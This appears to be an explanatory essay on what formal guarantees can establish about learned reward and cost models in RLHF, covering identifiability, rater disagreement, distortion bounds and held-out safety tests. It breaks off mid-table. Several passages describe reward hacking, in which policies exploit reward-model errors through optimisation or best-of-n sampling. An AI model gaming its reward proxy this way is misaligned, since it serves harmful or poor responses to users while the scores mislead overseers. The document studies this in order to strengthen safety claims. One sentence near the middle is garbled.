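# Formal Guarantees for Safety Claims About Learned Reward Models

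## What a safety claim about a reward model says

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is used in place of a human judgement of how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because training an assistant involves millions of responses, too many for people to grade. Annotators compare tens of thousands of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their verdicts and then grades the responses produced in training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The system that produces the responses, here the assistant, is called the policy.

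When developers call a reward model safe, they usually base the claim on a test score. A formal guarantee is a theorem, or the output of a verification program, that bounds a specific quantity under stated assumptions. It is narrower than a claim based on a test score but stronger within its limits. To judge a guarantee, a reader has to know which quantity it bounds, and that depends on how developers build and use the model.

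### From comparisons to scores

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response y⁺ that an annotator preferred, and the response y⁻ that the annotator passed over. Nearly all reward modelling assumes that a hidden function r, the true reward, drives these choices through the Bradley–Terry model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, write it in the usual form:

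P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. A difference of 0 makes the choice a coin flip, a difference of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance of winning, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. The developer then looks for network weights φ that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the loss

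L(φ) = − average over the comparisons of log σ( r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻) )

A network that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on each comparison. The loss falls to 0.13 if the network scores the preferred response 2 points above the other and rises to 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so confident mistakes dominate the training.

A cost model is a reward model for harmfulness. Annotators mark the more harmful of two responses, the formula and the loss stay the same, and a higher score means a more harmful response.

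### From scores to a policy

With r_φ fixed, the developer adjusts the policy π so that its responses score well, subject to a penalty for moving far from a reference policy π_ref, normally the assistant as it stood before this stage:

maximise: average of r_φ(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself produces. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two policies behave identically. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises departure from the reference. A simpler way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

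The penalty exists because the learned score is only a proxy. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that they could measure the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those smaller models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

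### One cost model, three claims

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chat assistant. It has 50,000 comparisons in which annotators marked the more harmful response, and it trains a cost model C on them. It keeps another 4,000 cases back for testing, the number that Chittepu and colleagues reserved for the safety test in one of their experiments. Like them, it treats a cost above 0 as harmful. It then trains the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost low, and it would like to state publicly that its cost model is safe. That sentence could mean any of the following:

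- The accuracy claim: on pairs of responses that come from the same source as the training comparisons, C gives the higher cost to the more harmful response at least 90% of the time.
- The every-input claim: for each request on a fixed list of dangerous requests, and for every rewording that swaps in words from a fixed list of synonyms, C gives a complying answer a cost above 0.
- The policy claim: once the company has trained the assistant against C, at most 1 in 1,000 of its responses to users is harmful by the true standard, the one that C stands in for.

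Most published evidence concerns accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward, under a chosen distribution over pairs. That distribution is part of the claim. During RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so accuracy measured on a benchmark of other systems' responses may be misleading.

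High accuracy on a test set does not establish that a safety claim holds for every input. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guardrail classifiers, networks that flag harmful text, which is a job close to C's. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B was right on 98.5% of 200 test cases, and its three mistakes were all false alarms. For each classifier, the researchers then drew a box around the network's internal representations of 10,000 harmful examples and checked whether every point in the box scored above the threshold. All three classifiers failed this check. That alone would be weak evidence, because a box can contain points that no actual text produces. But some of the harmful examples used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, where the Llama classifier's threshold was 0.80. These were misclassifications that the 200 test cases had not revealed.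 The check covers only the network's final layer.

Satisfying the company's every-input claim also doesn't imply that a cost model can rank responses. A model that returned 5 for every response would satisfy the claim but couldn't rank any response above another.

The policy claim is the one that users care about, and it is the hardest to reach, because optimisation seeks out the reward model's errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states how little is needed: if *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*

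If a single bad response outscores the truly best one, maximising the score can lead the policy to the bad response. Such an error barely changes the average error. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's responses to some kind of prompt is harmful, and that the cost model C gives it a lower cost than any harmless response. If the company has the assistant draw 16 responses and keeps the one with the lowest cost, it serves a harmful response 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 draws and the same cost model, it serves one 63% of the time.

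Real reward models show milder versions of the problem. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that, when optimised mainly for harmlessness, refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model not used in training penalised them. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality, but quality dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat those that answer directly on validation tasks, but that this lead shrinks and often reverses once a policy is trained against them. The last two findings concern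 general quality, not harm, but they are evidence against inferring a claim about a policy from its reward model's accuracy.

A policy claim therefore needs more terms than an accuracy claim. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) distinguishes the distribution of responses on which the reward model was trained from the distribution that the optimised policy produces. The amounts of optimisation and preference data also matter. In the mathematical model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget exceeds roughly that logarithm, further optimisation brings no additional gain and risks exploiting the proxy's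 errors. Nobody can check the company's policy claim if it doesn't state a KL budget.

### What the probability ranges over

Guarantees in this field state that if certain assumptions hold, a quantity stays within a given limit. Many, though not all, hold only with a stated probability. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee that Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where g is the average cost of the assistant's responses minus a tolerance that the developer picks, and the confidence parameter δ is the largest probability with which the bound may fail. They assume that the test cases are independent, that their average is close to normally distributed, and that users' prompts keep the same distribution after release. Because g is calculated from the learned cost C, the guarantee remains true even if C gives low costs to some family of harmful responses, but it doesn't prevent those responses.

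Here the probability is over the random choice of sample. With δ = 0.05, a company that repeated the process many times on fresh data would end up with an unsafe model, by the standard of C, in at most 5% of the repetitions. This is different from a 5% chance that a given response is harmful. The two are easy to confuse because many results contain both kinds of probability. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix a single prompt and study how often a language model answers it harmfully, so the probability of harm is over the model's random choice of words. If 1,000 sampled answers contain no harmful one, the standard interval at 99% confidence puts that probability at no more than 0.53%. The 99% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, at least 99% of the intervals would contain the true probability of harm for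 that one prompt; the result doesn't cover other prompts.

In Bayesian results, the probability can be taken over theories. A prior assigns weights to the possible theories before the data arrive, and Bayes' rule uses the data to update those weights into a posterior. Suppose the posterior spreads its weight equally over 100 theories, of which 99 predict no harm from a given response and one predicts certain harm. The averaged probability of harm is 1%, but harm is certain if that one theory is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) avoid this averaging by using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Their δ is then a probability over the data that the true theory might have generated. The prior still matters, because the less weight it gave the true theory, the more theories have to count as plausible.

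Some guarantees involve no probability at all. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition in which each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool either proves that the property holds, finds an input that violates it, or reaches no conclusion. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A proof is a worst-case guarantee that applies to every input that meets the input condition, however rare, but to no others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) generalises this dependence on stated conditions. In the programme it sets out, a guarantee is relative to a model of the world and to a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to prove.

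### Model classes, priors and empty bounds

The model class is the set of functions or theories the learner chooses from. For C, it contains every function the network can compute with some setting of its weights. Realizability is the assumption that the true function or theory is in this class. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if the comparisons follow a true reward in the class, then the best policy for the fitted reward model is, with high probability, nearly the best under the true reward. When realizability fails, or when annotators do not choose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the setting is misspecified, and more data of the same kind may not close the gap between that policy and the best one.

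Some results also use a prior without requiring anyone to believe it. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies one such result, a PAC-Bayes theorem, to reward models. The prior in this theorem is a probability distribution over possible network weights that is fixed in advance, and the posterior is any distribution over them that the developer picks after training. The theorem holds for every prior, but a badly chosen one makes the bound larger.

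A bound is vacuous if it is true but adds nothing to what was already known. An upper bound of 1.3 on an error rate is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. A bound of 0.5 is hardly better for the company's accuracy claim, because flipping a coin ranks half of all pairs correctly. Bounds for large networks easily become vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a prior that favours models with short descriptions, so a tight bound requires representing the changes made in training with very few parameters.

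The main types of guarantee differ in all these respects:

| Type | What it assumes | What it concludes | What the probability ranges over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Independent test cases from the same distribution as in use; model fixed before the test | Average error or learned cost is at most the measured value plus a margin | Draw of the test cases | Chittepu and colleagues |
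| PAC-Bayes | Independent training cases; bounded loss; prior fixed before the data | Average error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the KL divergence between posterior and prior | Draw of the training set | Song and colleagues |
| Network verification | A specification that captures the intended property; a sound tool | The property holds on every input in the set, or a counterexample exists | Nothing (worst-case) | Kaulen and colleagues |
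| Coverage bound | Small error on the training distribution; a policy that stays within what that distribution covers | Gap between learned and true average reward is at most the training error times a coverage coefficient | Nothing in this step; prompts and responses once the averages are estimates | Tang and colleagues |
| Bayesian bound | Truth in the model class with non-zero prior weight | True probability of harm is at most the highest that any plausible theory predicts | Data that the true theory generates | Bengio and colleagues |

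## What preference data can and cannot determine

A reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong about the true reward, because some facts about the true reward have no effect on the data. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it down only to a set of candidates. This ambiguity matters only for claims that are true under some of the remaining candidates and false under others.

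### Adding a term that depends only on the prompt

Take any reward function r, and let b be any function of the prompt alone. Define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + b(x) − r(x, y⁻) − b(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so r and r′ assign the same probability to every choice and have the same loss on every dataset. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the general result that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. Suppose the company's cost model C assigns costs of 3 and 1 to two answers about household chemicals. A second model that assigns them −2 and −4 fits equally well, because the gap is 2 in both.

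The term b does not affect policy training or best-of-n sampling. In the KL-penalised objective, it adds the same amount, its average over prompts, for every policy, and best-of-n sampling only ranks responses to a single prompt. But b matters when someone compares scores across prompts or against a fixed number. The company's every-input claim requires dangerous answers to score above 0. C may satisfy this while its equally well-fitting rival does not, so justifying the threshold requires some absolute judgements as well as comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for reward models that predict both a mean and a spread for each response. Pairwise data alone identify neither the mean nor the spread, but both become identifiable if the developer also knows the probability that the response's value exceeds each of two fixed levels.

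The unit of reward also depends on an assumption, because if annotators choose with probability σ(β × reward difference), doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 2 points therefore reflects how consistently annotators agree with each other or themselves, and may not reflect how much harm is at stake.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

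Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the ambiguity for tasks with many steps. In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward for each transition. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. They call a data source adequate for a use if any two reward functions that would generate the same data also give the same result in that use.

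Two kinds of change to the reward recur in their theorems. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question (reward 0) and then answers (reward 5), with γ = 0.9. The return is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Now let Φ be 10 for the state between the two steps and 0 at the start and the end. The rewards become 9 and −5, and the return is still 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Someone who inspected the new step rewards would conclude that the answer was harmful, although the return for the complete run is the same.

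The other kind is redistribution across next states. When an action can lead to several next states, the rewards for reaching them may change freely as long as their average stays the same.

| Data, in unlimited supply | What Skalse and colleagues prove it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The policy of an expert who takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
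| The policy of an expert who errs at random, less often when the stakes are higher | Potential shaping and redistribution across next states |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with one shared value of Φ at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of any two stretches | At least the overall scale, and in some environments any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero; rewards of impossible transitions |

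The prompt-only term is a version of potential shaping. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), so the return shifts by an amount that depends only on that state. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between runs with different starting states, so Φ must be equal at all of them. In chat data, annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own shift.

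Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. A person who always picks the better option reveals only how the options rank, but when people err more often on close calls, their error rate also shows how close each call was. Skalse and colleagues stress that this extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

Most of the ambiguity is harmless for one important use, finding an optimal policy in the same environment that supplied the data. Nearly all the data sources are adequate for this. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which give only the order of outcomes, and the order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, scoring three outcomes 0, 6 and 10 gives the same order as scoring them 0, 1 and 10. A coin flip between the worst and the best is worth 5 on both scales, which is less than the middle outcome on the first scale and more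 on the second.

Using the learned reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and each has a true reward of 1. Rewards of 10 and −8 have the same average, so an expert's demonstrations cannot rule them out. If the second outcome becomes 90% likely after deployment, the action's average learned reward is −6.2, while its true average is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities differ between the two environments, a reward that fits the demonstrations can give an action any value. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action, and it covers data derived from policies but not noisy comparisons of behaviour.

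### When people do not choose as the model assumes

All of these theorems assume that people generate the data in the way the learning algorithm expects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. They call the assumed link between reward and behaviour the behavioural model. They expect it always to be somewhat misspecified, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for when a misspecification is tolerable. Some require the inferred reward to be equivalent to the true one, and others require it to be within a chosen distance of the true one.

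The algorithm takes the behaviour of people whose true reward is R and searches for a reward R′ that would produce the same behaviour under its own model of how people act. A difference between that model and how people actually act is tolerable if R′ is a good enough substitute for R, whatever R is.

The Boltzmann-rational model makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of β times its value, so the inferred gap in value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β. A developer who needs only the optimal actions can tolerate large departures from this model, as long as people choose the truly best action most often in every state. Inferring the size of the gap requires the model to be almost exactly right. With β = 1, frequencies of 70% and 30% imply a gap of 0.85, while frequencies of 90% and 10% imply a gap of 2.20.

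Random labeling errors can hide how severe a harm is. If annotators click at random in 2% of cases, they mark the less harmful response as worse 1% of the time, even when the other is catastrophic. The Bradley–Terry gap fitted to that pair therefore cannot exceed ln 99, about 4.6. True gaps of 10 and 100 both come out as roughly 4.6, so the fitted gap still shows which response is worse but not how much worse.

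A more realistic behavioural model may not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people who discount the future hyperbolically, as behavioural research suggests they do. In their example, a gym membership costs 1, exercise costs 16, and the later benefit is worth 30, with costs and benefits t steps away divided by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person signs up. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person does not exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations from such people do not, in general, contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the algorithm models the discounting correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an algorithm that learns the behavioural model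 and the reward together by preferring jointly simple explanations will always admit degenerate ones.

### Raters who disagree

Misspecification also arises when every annotator is consistent but annotators differ from one another. Suppose 75% of them mildly prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 25% would be badly harmed by A. Each always votes for the answer that is better for them. With d for the fitted score of A minus that of B, the average loss is

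L(d) = −0.75 · log σ(d) − 0.25 · log σ(−d)

Suppose 75% of voters prefer A to B, and A harms the other 25%. The expected logistic loss on the score difference d has derivative σ(d) − 0.75, so it is lowest at d = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10 in favour of A. This result doesn't depend on how severe the harm is. If A benefits each member of the majority by 1 and harms each member of the minority by h, its average value is 0.75 − 0.25h, which is 0.5 when h = 1 and −24.25 when h = 100. The fitted score difference is 1.10 in both cases. A hundred times more data would only estimate ln 3 more precisely. A test on fresh votes wouldn't expose the error either, because the model already agrees with 75% of the votes on this pair, which is the most any model can achieve.

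The figure of ln 3 depends on everyone voting reliably. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives each person a separate Bradley–Terry model, so mild preferences produce noisy votes. In its example, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M. However large M becomes, the option still wins just over 51% of votes and gets the higher fitted score. With noisy votes, the outcome does depend on the strength of the majority's preference. In the 75% case with very severe harm, A wins only if its value to the majority exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Below that, the majority's votes are too noisy to outweigh a minority that votes unanimously against A.

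Aouad and colleagues also explain why strong preferences have so little influence on the fitted reward. When differences between responses are normally distributed and values are linear in the responses' features, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of individual preferences, where each person's weight is the average variance of their votes. On a single pair, someone who votes 50–50 has a variance of 0.25 and someone who votes 99–1 has a variance of about 0.01, so a person's influence on the direction falls to zero as their votes approach certainty.

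*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the annotations but is not an input to the reward model. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fit to uniformly sampled pairs ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of votes and C in 60%, while B beats A in 40% and C in every vote. The average win rates are therefore 60% for A and 70% for B, and the fitted model puts B first. If C is removed from the data, the model puts A first. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included.

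Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover even the ranking of responses by average utility from comparisons alone. The fitted ranking does match average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. They also tested the effect of hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then counted how often each model preferred a harmful reply when given a jailbreak prompt, which is designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness, 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined one. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each response, and judged the response by the low end, lowered the rate to 13.4%.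 Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model.

### How much average utility the method can lose

Since comparisons cannot identify average utility, researchers have turned to bounding the loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a method as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method achieves. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person votes by a personal Bradley–Terry model with a common β. If each person supplies a single comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

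(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The proof constructs populations that look identical in the data. For β = 5, suppose about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. But every comparison comes out 50–50, because the minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one. Collecting more comparisons therefore cannot reveal which answer is special.

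Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the reward model and trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted policy, attains this bound. RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 6.4 for β = 5. With a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the distortion grows exponentially in β. In these cases, most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces, so the fitted scores are accurate for that response but poor for the responses the policy has to choose between.

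Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the exponential result. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, analyses RLHF with clipped rewards. The version presented at ICML 2026 concludes that RLHF is nearly as good on average as the best possible model when the training responses come from the same distribution as the reference policy's outputs, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The reply weakens the case against RLHF in particular, but it doesn't overturn the general lower bound, which holds even for a uniform reference policy and any way of choosing pairs. A developer who relies on the reply's conclusion should be able to show where the training responses came from.

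Knowing which groups users belong to can reduce distortion. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves the optimal distortion factor for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, and comes close to a distortion of 1 in groups whose members share a favourite response. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The algorithm must observe group membership both in training and in use, so its guarantee does not cover a harmed minority that is not on the list.

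Another remedy is to assume more about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues prove that if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority's choice on each pair also has the higher average utility. A loss function that counts wrong predictions without regard to their confidence then recovers the ranking by average utility. In simulations built from models of real survey respondents, where symmetry was not imposed, this loss function reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But preferences are highly asymmetric when most people gain a little and a few lose severely, so the guarantee does not cover safety claims about harms to minorities.

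### Ratings in place of comparisons

Numerical ratings from annotators can record how severe a harm is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's utilities converges to the average utility, so in the 75–25 example with h = 100 it would score A 24.25 below B. In practice, a scale from 1 to 5 limits how much harm a rating can express, and ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the response. For instance, annotators may give low marks to every answer on an unpleasant topic.

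Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when a developer who has ratings should train on the differences between them instead. Their pointwise method fits scores to the ratings, while their pairwise method fits score differences to rating differences for responses to the same prompt. They replace realizability with what they call weak realizability, under which the true reward is f*(x, y) + b*(x), where f* belongs to the model class and b* can be any function of the prompt. The approximation error ε is the smallest average squared gap between the true reward and any function in the class, and it can be large purely because of b*.

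The pointwise method can rank answers wrongly however many ratings it has. Suppose f* gives answers A and B the scores 1 and 0, and b* adds 2 to each, so the average ratings are 3 and 2. Suppose also that the class contains only f* and a wrong function that gives A and B the scores 2 and 3. The wrong function is off by 1 on each rating and f* is off by 2, so the pointwise method picks the wrong function and ranks B above A. The pairwise method fits the difference between the ratings, which is 1, so it picks f*, which matches that difference exactly.

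For a class of M functions, Lee and colleagues bound the average squared error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average score from both the learned and the true reward. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pointwise: error ≤ 2ε + [ (22F² + 4FR)/Nₓ + 18σ²/N ] · log(M/δ)

Pairwise: error ≤ (8/3) · [ 7F²/Nₓ + (12σ² + 8FR)/N ] · log(2M/δ)

Here Nₓ is the number of prompts, N the total number of rated responses, F the largest score in the class, R the largest rating in absolute value, and σ² a bound on the variance of the rating noise. For 10,000 prompts with five responses each, a million functions, F = 1, R = 5, σ² = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0, the pointwise bound is 0.077 and the pairwise bound is 0.081. If prompt-only drift raises ε to 0.5, the pointwise bound rises to 1.08 and the pairwise bound stays at 0.081. With ten times as many prompts, the pairwise bound falls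 to 0.008, but the pointwise bound falls only to 1.008 because its 2ε term does not shrink with more data. That pointwise bound is vacuous, since a model that gave every response the same score would have an error of at most 1.

For finite classes, the pairwise method is the safer choice when prompt-only drift is likely. For scores that are linear in a fixed set of features, Lee and colleagues find that differencing removes the bias from b* but can increase the variance when informative pairs are rare. In their synthetic tests without drift, the pointwise method did better. They also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations, using ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, the pairwise scorers chose better responses than the pointwise ones, and with 512 they reduced the shortfall from the best available choice by between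 9.7% and 24.0%. The theory covers squared error on numerical ratings, and whether the trade-off also holds for Bradley–Terry training is an open question.

The company with the cost model C must choose whether to use differencing. Differencing protects the ranking of responses by discarding everything that responses to the same prompt have in common, including the absolute level of harm, but the company's claim about every input is about that level.

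## Testing the trained model on held-out data

The simplest guarantee requires no theory of how the network learned. The company freezes the model, draws fresh cases from the source that its claim is about, has people label them, and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate. The bound is valid for any network size or training method because the frozen model is a fixed function. However, the cases must be independent of one another, and nobody may have used them to build or choose the model.

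### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose each test case produces a loss between a and b, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m cases,

true average ≤ measured average + (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With 4,000 cases, losses of 0 or 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.019. The company therefore needs a measured accuracy of about 92% to claim that its cost model C ranks at least 90% of pairs correctly. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

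A margin of 1.9 percentage points is far too wide for the policy claim, which allows 1 harmful response in 1,000. When a test finds no failures at all, a sharper bound applies. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). A rate above ln(1/δ)/n would make a clean result less likely than δ, so after n clean cases the company can state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

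p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

For 4,000 clean cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.0/4,000, or about 0.075%, which is enough for the policy claim. A single failure among the 4,000 would raise the bound to about 0.12%, and the claim would no longer follow. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean cases at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that to 4.6 million, about 1.5 times as many, whereas bounding a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

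These figures assume that labellers recognise every failure. If they notice only half of the harmful responses, 4,000 cases with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, not 0.075%. The figures also assume 4,000 independent draws. Ten rewordings of each of 400 prompts would provide less information, because a model that handles one rewording well probably handles the others well too.

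The bound also changes if the company tests several versions of the model on the same cases and releases one that passes. The more versions it tests, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by chance. With 20 versions, the company can correct for this by allowing each a failure probability of δ/20, which gives a bound of ln(400)/4,000, or 0.15%, for any version that passes every case.

### Building the test into training

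In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues turned this kind of test into a requirement on the training algorithm. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a trained model behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm must keep g at or below 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. They call such algorithms Seldonian. In one example, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. In 200 trials it never chose a treatment that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, while a comparable standard algorithm often did. The framework does not address harms that the user did not think of.

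Chittepu and colleagues apply this framework to chat assistants in a method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF, or HC-RLHF. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had already trained assistants to be helpful subject to a limit on average cost, in *Safe RLHF*, but without a guarantee that the finished assistant would respect the limit. HC-RLHF adds a safety margin during training and a test at the end:

1. The developer splits the prompts into a training part and a safety part, and leaves the safety part untouched.
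2. Using the training part, the developer trains a candidate policy to maximise a learned helpfulness reward. The policy must stay close to the reference policy and satisfy a pessimistic cost constraint: average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ, where τ is the chosen threshold.
3. The candidate answers each prompt in the safety part, and C scores the answers. The developer computes an upper bound on the average cost from Student's t-test: U = average + t × standard deviation / √m.
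4. If U is at or below the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Training reuses the same data thousands of times, which makes a candidate look safer than it is, and the factor K compensates for this. Chittepu and colleagues set K to 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the batch size and m is the number of safety prompts. For a batch of 128 responses, 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5, so training aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold. This margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the held-out test, but the guarantee does not depend on K.

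Suppose the safety scores have a standard deviation of 4. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the test adds a margin of 1.28 × 4/63.2, or 0.08. At τ = 0, a candidate with an average cost of −0.5 passes, since U = −0.42, but one with an average of −0.05 gets "No Solution Found", since U = 0.03.

The proof of the guarantee, their Theorem 4.2, is short. The algorithm fails only if it returns an unsafe candidate, which requires g > 0 and U ≤ 0, and therefore g > U. Since U is an upper bound on g with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm fails with probability at most δ. Returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but this doesn't guarantee that whatever model the company uses instead is safe.

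As printed, the algorithm compares the bound on average cost with 0, and the proof treats average cost as g. Both steps are correct only when τ = 0. With a stricter threshold such as −4, the developer must first subtract τ from every score, or a policy with an average cost of −1 would pass.

The theorem limits how often the whole procedure releases an unsafe model, but not what share of released models are unsafe. If 1,000 companies each trained an unsafe candidate, up to about 100 could pass at δ = 0.1, and every released model would be unsafe.

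The experiments add little to the proof. Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on resampled training sets of 1,000 at δ = 0.1, and no trial returned an unsafe model. With no failures in 30 trials, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, barely below the 10% limit the theorem guarantees. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials did not show whether it would reject an unsafe one.

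A second experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 safety cases. It checked each method once at each of five thresholds, measuring safety by learned cost on a large held-out set:

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
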